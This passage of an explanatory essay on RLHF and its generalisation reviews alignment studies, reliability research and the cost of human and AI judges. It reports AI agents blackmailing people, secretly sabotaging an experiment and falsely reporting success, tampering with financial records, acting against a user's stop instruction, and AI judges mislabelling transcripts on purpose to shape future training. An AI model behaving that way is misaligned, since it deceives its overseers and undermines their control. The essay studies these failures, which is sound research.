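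They conclude that the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's alignment training was ordinary RLHF on chats without tool use. That had been enough for models used mostly for chat, but the email agent could also use tools.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* describes a scaled-down rerun of the alignment training on a smaller model. The rate of misbehaviour fell slightly and levelled off early, but it should have risen if the training had rewarded blackmail. In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that the model treated the scenario as the start of a drama and acted like the AIs in such stories.

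The evidence against the second explanation is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that misbehaviour kept falling during later reinforcement learning, but this training used harmlessness tasks, so we can infer little from it about the effects of training on mathematics or code.

The most direct test of the gap would be to repeat Claude 4's training with tool use included. The closest experiment added tool descriptions and more varied developer instructions to chats in which users made harmful requests. Although the tools were not useful for any of the requests, misbehaviour in the workplace tests fell somewhat faster than with the plain chats.

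### Training on actions and training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4 additional examples to imitate. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests, which gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime:

| Examples added | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| An AI resists temptation in dilemmas much like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
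| The same kind of dilemma, but the AI also explains its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More examples with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Every example in the second row showed the right action in a situation very like the test, but the effect was small. Adding the reasons worked much better. The advice examples were the most efficient, although the AI in them only talked to a user and faced no dilemma itself. The effect may have carried over because a reason such as "this would deceive the people I work for" applies to many more situations than the example that illustrates it.

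When the researchers used scores from Claude's RLHF reward model to choose which examples to keep, the result was even worse than 15%. They think the reward model was poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in these dilemmas. Training Claude longer against it would therefore probably not have corrected Claude's behaviour in them.

Claude wrote the better examples, guided by its constitution, a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave and why. None of them came from human comparisons. In the most important step, a final rewrite, Claude revised each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, misbehaviour stayed at 19%. Another method used documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, and cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These experiments support adding written principles to RLHF, but they do not test how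 much comparisons of agents using tools would have reduced misbehaviour.

A good test result can mislead. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the tests, and its blackmail rate dropped to almost zero, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had broader training. According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test. Kutasov and colleagues caution that this doesn't guarantee good behaviour in other situations, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards, for instance in coding tasks that encourage it.

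### New failures in summer 2026

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for situations that the training had missed. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, they wrote new workplace scenarios and had an AI auditor play the people and computer systems in them. They ran each scenario 20 times per model and used GPT-5.5 to sort the transcripts.

In one scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment that would remove part of another model's ability to describe its own states, and the project leader overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11 of them. In one of those 11, it replaced a data file with zeros, so that the experiment did nothing, and then reported success. Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did. Many of them interfered openly, including Claude Opus 4.6 in 13 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 5.

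In another scenario, the founder of a failed startup has paid himself $35,000 and wants to hide it in the records. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

GPT-5.5 also failed in opposite directions. In one run it removed the payment from a file at the founder's request. In another it sent warnings to the investors from the founder's own laptop, after he had told it to stop acting. In a third it refused to send a misleading notice, as it should under OpenAI's published rules. This behaviour was unpredictable in two of the senses distinguished earlier, because the situation was new and the results varied from run to run. Training the model to be more obedient in general would make the first failure more likely, and training it to be more independent would make the second more likely.

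A third test concerns AI judges. Lynch and colleagues gave models 18 transcripts in which an AI had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, for example to help with mass surveillance. The model had to label each AI as compliant or non-compliant with the instruction, and the correct label was always "non-compliant". The researchers changed only what the prompt said about how the labels would affect training:

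| Stated use of the labels | Wrong labels, Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong labels, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" trains future models not to refuse | 85.6% | 74.4% |
| "Compliant" trains future models not to act that way | 16.7% | 3.3% |

The transcripts and the right answers were the same in both rows, so many of the judges evidently chose the label for its effect on future models. The standard way of fitting a reward model assumes that a judge's choice depends only on the quality of the behaviour, which was not true here. With a stricter definition of "compliant", Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell to 6.7%, but the model gave no usable label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it refused. GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11.1% of the transcripts under the first condition. The researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to regard as morally important, so the gap between the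 two companies' models may be specific to this test.

In the last scenario, a model found that its company had published a misleading safety result. After the system blocked Claude Opus 4.5's own emails, the model helped a hesitant employee raise the matter with outsiders. Models rarely leaked the information themselves, and the one that did so most often leaked it in 3 of 20 runs.

These rates don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept adjusting the scenarios until something went wrong, and they worked on some models more than others. A model that never failed in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to 16%. The models may also have noticed that they were being tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the possibility in 12 of its 20 runs of the research scenario. In separate work that Lynch and colleagues cite, suppressing the internal signals by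 which Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises tests raised its blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. The study also can't show why other companies' models failed, because it doesn't examine how those companies trained them.

### What theory can promise

A mathematical guarantee, which would be more reassuring than passed tests, exists for a simplified case. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on how far a policy's results can differ between its training data and new data. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where *n* is the amount of training data, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features and that the training data cover those features well enough. If a model trained on chats were given a company's email account, its training data would probably not cover the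 features well enough, and collecting more chats would not help.

### The goblins

The effects of training can also spread further than intended. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared in ChatGPT's answers 175% more often than before, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The models used the creatures in metaphors, and later versions did so more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this to a feature that let users choose a personality for the chatbot.

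One of the personalities was "Nerdy", which was instructed to use playful language. It produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as common per answer with the personality as without it. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". A reward designed to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the answers containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

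The company gave this reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality. But as creature words became more common under that personality during training, they also increased by nearly the same proportion without it. A neural network uses the same weights in both cases, so changing its behaviour in one can easily change its behaviour in the other.

The model's own answers, including some that mentioned goblins, then became examples for further training, creating a feedback loop that reinforced the habit. OpenAI found many answers mentioning goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5, as well as answers mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause. The company has since dropped the personality and the reward, filtered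 the training data, and given its coding agent, Codex, an instruction not to mention goblins.

OpenAI does not state whether people's comparisons, an AI judge or a written rule produced the Nerdy reward. The case is therefore evidence about rewards in general and shows only that comparisons might have the same effect. The goblins were an unforeseen way of scoring well within the Nerdy personality, and they also appeared outside it, where the training was not meant to apply.

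Judges comparing answers could easily have missed this habit. OpenAI remarks that a single "little goblin" can be harmless or even charming, so a judge who sees one pair of answers has little reason to reject it. It becomes annoying only over many conversations, just as the boat's circling becomes obvious only over many laps. Flattery is easier to object to, because a single flattering answer can do harm.

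### New prompts and less variety

The blackmail and goblin examples are individual cases. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured more systematically how well RLHF carries over to new prompts. They took LLaMA, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and compared a version trained only to imitate example answers with one that had also gone through RLHF afterwards. GPT-4 stood in for a human judge and compared both versions' answers with reference answers.

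The first task tested models trained to summarise Reddit posts on news articles. The RLHF model did better than the imitating model on both kinds of text. But both got worse by about the same amount on news, so RLHF improved the summaries without making the model more adaptable. The reward model still worked well on news, where it agreed with human judges on 71.6% of comparisons between summaries, compared with 75.8% on Reddit posts.

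In the second task, models had to follow new kinds of instruction. The RLHF model's advantage over the imitating model grew most on the least familiar kind, which combined several steps in one request. On easier changes, the RLHF model adapted about as well as the imitating model or slightly worse, depending on the measure.

RLHF also made the answers more alike. The researchers had each model write 16 summaries for each of 500 texts. The RLHF model's summaries of the same text were much more similar in wording and meaning. Its summaries of different texts were also slightly more similar, which suggests that it wrote in much the same style whatever the text. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced variety further, even though it should have preserved it.

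If "unpredictable" means that outputs vary from one run to the next, this loss of variety is an improvement, at least for wording. It is a drawback for anyone who wants several different stories or ideas. These findings come from small models from 2023, but researchers were still studying the loss of variety in 2026, for instance in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026).

### Do mistakes fall where people expect them?

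People can work safely with an unreliable tool if they know when it fails. Someone who knows that a chatbot can't add will use a calculator. But if the chatbot adds fifty-digit numbers correctly and then gets "Add 3913 and 92" wrong, it is hard to know when to use one. The example comes from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), a study of 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families.

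The models added numbers, solved anagrams, named large cities near a given place, answered science questions and reorganised information such as schedules. Each task came in 15 natural wordings. In one study, people estimated how likely an average person was to fail at questions like these, which gave each question a difficulty score from 0 to 100. In a second study, people judged whether the models' answers were correct.

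On average, models made more mistakes on questions that people thought were harder, but they made some mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy, even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions, although it was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty.

Early models often gave no usable answer to a question they couldn't solve. The models with further training usually gave a plausible wrong answer instead, and they did not decline to answer more often as questions got harder. People checking the answers often accepted wrong ones, even on questions they could tell were hard. Easy additions and a wider range of anagrams were the only questions on which both models and checkers made few mistakes. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the training had penalised answers that sounded uncertain.

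On the other hand, the further training made models correct more often and less sensitive to wording. So the study found that similar requests got more consistent results, but it also found a problem with predicting which new requests will go wrong.

RLHF is only partly responsible for these changes. The study contains nine exact pairs of a model before and after further training. Six are pairs of BLOOM models, whose further training used examples of many tasks and no human feedback. Only the three LLaMA 2 pairs involved RLHF, together with other safety training.

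None of the 32 models reasoned at length or used tools, as later models do. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of examples of the same problems in later systems, including OpenAI's early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview. These are anecdotes, so they show that the problems continued but not how common they were.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people seeing a model succeed or fail at one question and then guessing whether it would succeed at another. The guesses followed consistent patterns but did not always match the models' abilities. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because people who had seen them do well on some questions also trusted them on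 others where that trust was not justified.

### Consistently wrong or erratically wrong?

When a trained model does fail, it may make the same mistake every time or a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the proportions by asking models each question at least 30 times and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

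Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. With the version of the formula that uses squared differences, a multiple-choice question gives results like these:

| The model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always option B, which is wrong | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
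| Right half the time, otherwise B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Right 90% of the time, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The last model is the best of the three and also the most incoherent, because its few mistakes are exceptions to what it usually does. A high incoherence figure therefore means that a model's remaining mistakes are hard to predict, not that the model is worse.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their mistakes were. Because harder questions take longer and could explain this, the researchers also compared shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were clearly more incoherent, although about as accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were less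 incoherent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But this concerns variation between runs, and the tasks had known right answers and, in their view, no serious fault in the training goal. They worry that where the goal is badly specified, systematic error would come to dominate as models improve. The boat in the lagoon had a badly specified goal. The study also did not compare models before and after RLHF, so it can't show whether human comparisons make mistakes more or less erratic.

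*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models released over two years on two benchmarks and found only small gains in reliability, while accuracy rose much faster. It scores consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The paper scores predictability separately, based on whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, because a user who is warned that the agent may be wrong can check its work.

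A single trial can miss such problems completely. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several completed it flawlessly on one run and failed outright on another.

Averaging several attempts makes answers more consistent. When Hägele and colleagues combined up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. But 32 attempts cost about 32 times as much as one, and an agent can't use averaging to correct an action it can't undo, such as sending an email.

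## What does human judgement cost, and can it be made cheaper?

Most remedies for a faulty reward model need more human judgement: new comparisons during training, several judges per question, or more time for each answer. This looked affordable in 2017. According to Christiano and colleagues, contractors spent 3 to 5 seconds on a typical comparison, so an experiment with human judges needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons took about 5 hours, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. Training the agent took about a day on a rented machine with one graphics card and cost about $25.

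Christiano and colleagues concluded that further savings on human judgement would soon bring little benefit. Training an agent on one game cost about $61 in total, and would still have cost $25 without any human judgement. Their conclusion holds for clips that anyone can judge in seconds, but not for work that takes an expert an hour to check.

### Where the thousandfold saving comes from

Suppose an agent takes 5 million steps during training, and a person needs 4 seconds to score each one. Scoring them all would take about 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work. If the person instead makes 5,000 comparisons at 4 seconds each, they finish in under 6 hours, and a reward model trained on those comparisons scores the 5 million steps. Christiano and colleagues put the reduction at roughly a thousandfold.

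The saving depends on the reward model generalising well from few examples. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) sets out the underlying assumption that, as comparisons accumulate, a reward model's errors should shrink faster than a policy's, because recognising a good answer is often easier to learn than producing one.

Leike and colleagues point out that a reward model also spares the judge the harder job of working out which actions led to the result. To judge a game of Go, a person needs to know who won, but not which moves won it. The learning algorithm identifies those moves by trial and error, which uses computing time instead of human time.

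### Longer work costs more to judge

A reward model reduces the number of judgements needed but not the time each one takes, which grows with the length of the material. Text takes longer to judge than short clips. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), people needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and another 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. When they made three comparisons after one reading, the average time per comparison, including reading, fell to about 2.3 minutes. Comparing was still quicker than writing a summary, which took 4 minutes plus the reading time.

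Leike and colleagues imagined an agent that writes novels. An unaided judge would have to read each novel in full. The table shows what 5,000 comparisons would take for different kinds of work, assuming judges earn $50 an hour and read 250 words a minute.

| What the judge compares | Time per comparison | Hours for 5,000 | Pay for 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two game clips | 4 seconds | 5.6 | $280 |
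| Two summaries of a passage | 2.3 minutes | 190 | $9,600 |
| Two pieces of work that take 30 minutes each to check | 1 hour | 5,000 | $250,000 |
| Two novels of 100,000 words | 13 hours | 67,000 | $3.3 million |

Modern agents that write software or research reports belong in the lower half of the table. If a company pays judges to skim this work, the judges miss the faults they were hired to catch.

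### What judges earn

The $50 an hour in the table is the median of 3,262 advertised rates on 5 December 2026, according to AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), a page that collects job adverts. The typical range was $35 to $150. The median is about seven times the minimum wage used in the 2017 estimate. For people who assess computer code, AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gave a median of $60.

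Expert pay varies much more. In law, medicine and finance, the median rate advertised to US residents ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October. At that rate, 5,000 hour-long comparisons would cost $2 million. These advertised rates may differ from what people earn, and many of the jobs involve writing prompts or example answers as well as judging.

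Comparing short answers costs far less. *The Economics of Alignment*, a blog post, estimates 30 to 67 cents per pair. At those prices, the roughly one million comparisons used for Meta's language model Llama 2 would have cost between $300,000 and $670,000. Earlier projects used fewer comparisons. OpenTrain's *How to scope an RLHF data program*, a guide from a company that supplies such data, lists 64,832 for OpenAI's work on summaries. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it lists about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and about 40 contractors.

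According to Lambert, a smaller contract for comparison data costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over about six weeks. Buyers should expect to throw away much of the early data because it is poor, and they have to book judges for mathematics or programming weeks ahead. If the whole $500,000 went to judges paid $50 an hour, it would cover 10,000 hours, enough for 60,000 ten-minute comparisons or 10,000 hour-long ones.

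The schedule also matters for safety, since judges can correct a new exploit only while they are still making comparisons. If a team finds an exploit after its contract ends, it may have to wait for a new contract or go ahead without fresh comparisons.

### Ten times fewer comparisons

One way to cut the cost is to ask only questions whose answers will teach the reward model something. The largest reported saving comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained Gemma, a language model with 9 billion parameters, on up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, programming, mathematics and other subjects. For each prompt, the model wrote answers and a judge chose between two of them. The researchers compared four algorithms:

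- **Offline:** collect every choice using answers from the starting model, then fit the reward model and train the policy.
- **Periodic:** after every 25,600 choices, train a new reward model and a new policy on all the choices so far, and collect the next choices from that policy's answers.
- **Online:** adjust the existing reward model and policy after every 64 choices.
- **Information-directed exploration:** do the same as the online algorithm, but also pick the two answers whose comparison should be most informative.

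The fourth algorithm has the policy write 16 answers to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predict which answer in each pair the judge will prefer. The judge then sees the pair on which their predictions vary most. This resembles the 2017 ensemble, but the small networks share one large model, so they add less than 5% to its size.

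One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", because choosing between them settles how the comment should be classified.

The online algorithms also needed a correction. In earlier methods of this kind, quality collapsed after a certain number of updates. The usual update makes an answer more or less likely in proportion to

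p − ½

where *p* is the predicted chance that the answer beats another one. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge:

p − ½ + ε

If ε were 0.02, an answer with a 60% chance of winning would get a training signal of +0.12 instead of +0.10, and one with a 40% chance would get −0.08 instead of −0.10. Training therefore encourages good answers slightly more than it discourages bad ones. Adding ε stopped quality from collapsing, without the need to slow training down.

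The measure of success was how often the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's on 1,000 new prompts. With fewer than 20,000 choices, information-directed exploration did as well as the offline algorithm did with 200,000. At 67 cents a choice, that would reduce the cost from $134,000 to under $13,400. The online and periodic algorithms also did much better than the offline one. Much of the gain therefore comes from judging the model's current answers, and the rest comes from choosing which answers to compare.

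### The thousandfold gain is a projection

The headline figure is much larger. Asghari and colleagues expect a million choices under their algorithm to match a billion under the offline one, a thousandfold gain. No experiment came close to that scale. They fitted a curve to each algorithm's results and extended it:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

Here *w* is the share of comparisons won after *n* choices, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted separately for each algorithm. A larger *b* means faster improvement.

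The projection is very sensitive to these constants. For 20,000 choices with information-directed exploration to match 200,000 with the offline algorithm, and a million to match a billion, *b* must be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for the offline algorithm. If it were only 1.9 times as large, and 20,000 choices still matched 200,000, a million would match about 340 million. The tenfold gain was measured, but the thousandfold gain assumes that both curves keep their shape far beyond the data.

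The experiment used a reward model instead of people to simulate the choices. The reward model was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and had been trained on real human feedback. The program drew each choice at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, so the simulated judge sometimes chose the answer it scored lower. Real people also get tired, have biases and disagree with each other.

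The simulated judge also answers immediately, so the algorithm can update both models after every 64 choices, or about 310 times in 20,000 choices. If a supplier delivered human judgements weekly for six weeks, the algorithm could update on new data only six times, which is closer to the periodic algorithm. To get the full benefit, a company would need people who judge answers as the model writes them.

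A more serious problem for safety is that the same simulated judge provided the training choices and graded the final models. If the policy had learned to exploit that judge's mistakes, its measured success would have gone up. The experiment shows that a model can learn a judge's preferences from far fewer choices, but not that it behaves more predictably. Asghari and colleagues also left out details needed to reproduce the results.

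### When clever questions go wrong

An algorithm can target the right uncertainty and still select the wrong question for people to answer. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers, in which answer A is worth 1 point and answers B and C are worth nothing.

Suppose the algorithm's estimates of how B and C compare with A are uncertain. An earlier method adds a bonus to answers whose value is uncertain, so the policy gives B and C more often. The judge then keeps comparing B with C, which are equally bad, and these comparisons don't show how either compares with A. The policy almost entirely stops giving answer A, so the judge never makes the comparison that would correct the policy.

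Li and Yan prove that this trap can, with a probability of at least 16%, keep the policy far from the best one for up to ½ exp(r/β) rounds, where *r* is the largest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting. If r/β is 10, that is about 11,000 rounds.

Always comparing new answers with those of a fixed starting model can also fail, because if the starting model is poor, the new answer nearly always wins and the judge's choice provides little information. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and prove that this avoids the exponential delay. Their proof covers a simplified case with a fixed list of answers and no prompts.

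### Asking robots' owners better questions

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) observe in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that, apart from some small demonstrations, most robotics studies of preference learning use a simulated judge because of cost. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues made a similar observation in 2023 about research on learning reward models from few comparisons. Many reported savings are therefore reductions in the number of questions a program has to answer, and a person may find questions that are easy for a program slow or confusing.

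*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a method of this kind on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or hammering a nail. The robot plans its movements with learned models of its surroundings and of the reward, and favours plans that it predicts will earn a high reward or reduce its uncertainty. The method then selects pairs of clips with both high predicted reward and high uncertainty for comparison, to avoid wasting questions on behaviour that is unfamiliar but obviously useless.

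The method's average success rate over training was 76.1%, while three other methods with the same number of comparisons reached 60.8% to 62.6%. Without the new way of choosing questions, the average fell to 69.3%. A simulated judge made the comparisons using the true reward. A real robot that deliberately tries uncertain movements might also break something, a risk that doesn't arise in a simulator.

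Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, did test their method with people. In one of their examples, a person shows a robot arm how to carry a mug of coffee across a table. The person keeps the mug away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. The robot represents the reward as a weighted sum of features such as these distances, and sorts the features into three groups:

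- For features that the person taught well, such as the distance to the laptop, it keeps the weights it learned from the demonstrations.
- For features that the person neglected, such as the distance to people, it discards what it learned and starts again.
- For features that don't matter, such as the distance to an apple, it assumes a weight close to zero.

The robot then picks the pair of movements whose comparison should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. The two movements differ mainly in the neglected feature. The robot can also tell the person which feature to watch.

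In simulation, the resulting behaviour earned 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest difference in any single case was 30.8%, after four questions. In a study where 12 people answered ten questions per task, both the better choice of questions and the explanations significantly improved the learned reward. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer.

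The method has limits that matter for surprising actions. In the study with people, the researchers told the program which features had been neglected, so it didn't have to identify them. In some simulations, the explanations also stopped helping after a while. The simulated person looked only at the named feature, so the answers gave no information about how to balance it against the others. The most important limit is that the robot can only ask about features on its list, so it won't ask about the risk of spilling coffee on a cat if nobody listed that risk.

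Zhu and colleagues get comparisons from supervision, so nobody has to compare clips separately. A person watches a simulated car and takes over when it drives badly. The program treats the stretch before a takeover as worse than a stretch without one, and uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a model to these implied comparisons. People often react late, especially once they have begun to trust the car, so the program also needs an estimate of how late each takeover was. The method led to fewer crashes in simulation than methods that ignored the delay. It makes better use of a person's time, but someone still has to watch the car.

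### AI models as judges

The most drastic way to cut the cost is to have an AI model make the comparisons. Anthropic's constitutional AI, introduced in 2022, was the first large-scale version. People wrote a short list of principles, such as choosing the less harmful answer. A language model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to these principles, then chose between pairs of new answers. Those choices trained the reward model for harmlessness, while people still made the comparisons for helpfulness.

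*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its tests on summaries and chatbot answers, people liked models trained on AI choices about as much as models trained on human choices. Lambert writes in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods* that AI-made training data became useful only once models as capable as GPT-4 were available.

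A typical comparison by an AI judge works like this:

1. A program gives the judge the user's request, both answers and instructions for choosing between them. An example prompt in Lambert's textbook tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants.
2. The judge writes out its reasoning and ends with a verdict for one answer or a tie.
3. The program can repeat the question with the answers in the opposite order, and drop the pair if the verdict changes.
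4. The verdicts train a reward model exactly as human choices would. Alternatively, the judge scores the policy's answers directly during training.

AI choices are attractive mainly because they are cheaper than human ones. *The Economics of Alignment* calculates that an AI choice costs around 6 cents, about one eleventh of the 67 cents a human choice costs. AI choices are also much faster to collect, so a team can get new comparisons whenever it needs them. The saving should be larger for long pieces of work, since an AI model can read a long document much faster than a person.

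### Scoring guides

General principles are often too vague for specialised work, so AI companies pay experts to write a scoring guide, or rubric, for each task, for an AI judge to apply. A rubric for a legal memo might give points for naming the right statute and noticing a deadline, and deduct points for citing a case that doesn't exist.

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a project at Mercor, which supplies training data. Several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers checked the results. Mercor told reporters that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week.

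A guide is expensive to write, but reusing it spreads the cost over many attempts. If an expert takes four hours to write one at $50 an hour, it costs $200. If the agent then attempts the task 1,000 times during training, the expert's time costs 20 cents per attempt. Having a person spend an hour on each attempt would cost $50 per attempt at the same rate.

AI models can also write the guides. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) presents a method that does this for long programming tasks, using records of earlier attempts. It compares the computing cost of the guides with that of training a reward model:

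guides: k × C_run + m × k × C_judge

reward model: k × C_run + e × k × C_train

*k* is the number of earlier attempts, *C_run* is the cost of one attempt, and *m* and *e* are the numbers of passes through the records. *C_judge* and *C_train* are the costs of judging an attempt and of training on it. Suppose 100 attempts cost $1 each, judging one costs 10 cents, training on one costs 30 cents, and both methods make three passes. The guides cost $130 and the reward model $190. Most of that money is spent on running the agent, and neither formula includes human time.

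A scoring guide is in some ways a return to the written reward. An AI judge can interpret words such as "clear" or "misleading", which a simple program can't, but whoever writes the guide still has to foresee what will matter. An agent trained on the legal guide might learn to mention every deadline in the file, relevant or not, and the judge may not mark it down if the guide has no penalty for that.

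### How well do AI judges agree with people?

On ordinary chatbot answers, AI judges agree with people roughly as often as people agree with each other. In a 2023 test, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched expert choices 85% of the time when neither side called a tie, while the experts matched each other 81% of the time.

Average agreement doesn't show how the errors of people and AI judges differ. People's errors tend to be more scattered, so they partly cancel out. An AI judge tends to make the same error every time, such as favouring long answers, and asking it more questions doesn't correct it.

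AI judges are also known to prefer whichever answer comes first and text like their own. Swapping the order of the answers deals with the preference for the first one. Telling a judge to be impartial doesn't reliably remove these biases or the ones described earlier, which were favouring personalised answers and choosing labels for their effect on future models.

An AI judge can also pick the right answer for bad reasons. Developers often train these judges by rewarding them for picking the same answer as a person, but with only two options, a guess is right half the time. A judge that guesses correctly on familiar answers may have no basis for judging when the agent tries something new. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also uses written critiques from people in training, so that the judge learns what a person found wrong with an answer as well as which answer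 they chose. The resulting judges were right for flawed reasons much less often than other judges of similar size. Each training step took 17% to 26% longer, depending on model size, when the extra scoring ran in parallel.

### Dividing the work

Many teams could combine human and AI judges. In *RLTHF* (2025), an AI model labels all the comparisons, and a reward model trained on those labels helps to find the ones that are probably wrong. For instance, if the AI judge preferred one answer but the reward model scores the other higher, the label doesn't fit the general pattern. People correct these difficult cases and the process repeats, so human time goes to the comparisons on which the AI is least reliable.

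This works best for occasional mistakes. If the AI judge always prefers flattering answers, the reward model learns that pattern and gives those answers high scores. Nothing looks suspicious, so no person sees them. The same problem affects any system that asks for human review only when AI judges are uncertain or disagree.

Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies that train the latest models knows how much of the preference data comes from people and how much from AI. This makes it hard to tell how often a person still looks at what these models do during training.

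### What is lost when no person looks

The strongest reason to expect fewer surprises from human comparisons was that a judge can object to behaviour nobody had imagined. An AI judge can do this to some extent because it has learned a lot about what people dislike. But if it learned from much the same text as the agent, or is a copy of the same model, it is likely to miss some of the same problems. For example, if the agent has learned to treat a misleading shortcut as acceptable, the judge may accept it too.

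People also notice things outside the question they were asked. A person comparing two answers for accuracy might mention that both have started to sound oddly flattering, and a designer can then investigate. An AI judge that returns only a verdict gives no such warning. If it also writes out its reasoning, a warning there is useful only if someone reads it.

Having people check a small random share of the AI's judgements would recover part of this. Suppose an AI judges a million pairs for $60,000, and people check a random 1% of them at 67 cents each. The 10,000 checks add $6,700. If a surprising action appears in one pair out of 10,000, people have a 63% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). The checks have to include cases where the AI judge was confident, because a shared blind spot would be found there.

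Human judgement costs more for long tasks. If each check takes an hour and judges are paid $50 an hour, 10,000 checks cost $500,000, and a tired judge may still miss the one action that matters.

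## Which agents are trained on human comparisons in 2026?

In 2026, developers still use human preferences to train chat assistants, and some researchers use them to train robots. For agents that write software, much of the reward now comes from automatic checks. Developers have returned to written rewards for these agents because a person can compare two chat answers in a few minutes but may need hours to check an agent's work on a large program.

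### What developers disclose about chat assistants

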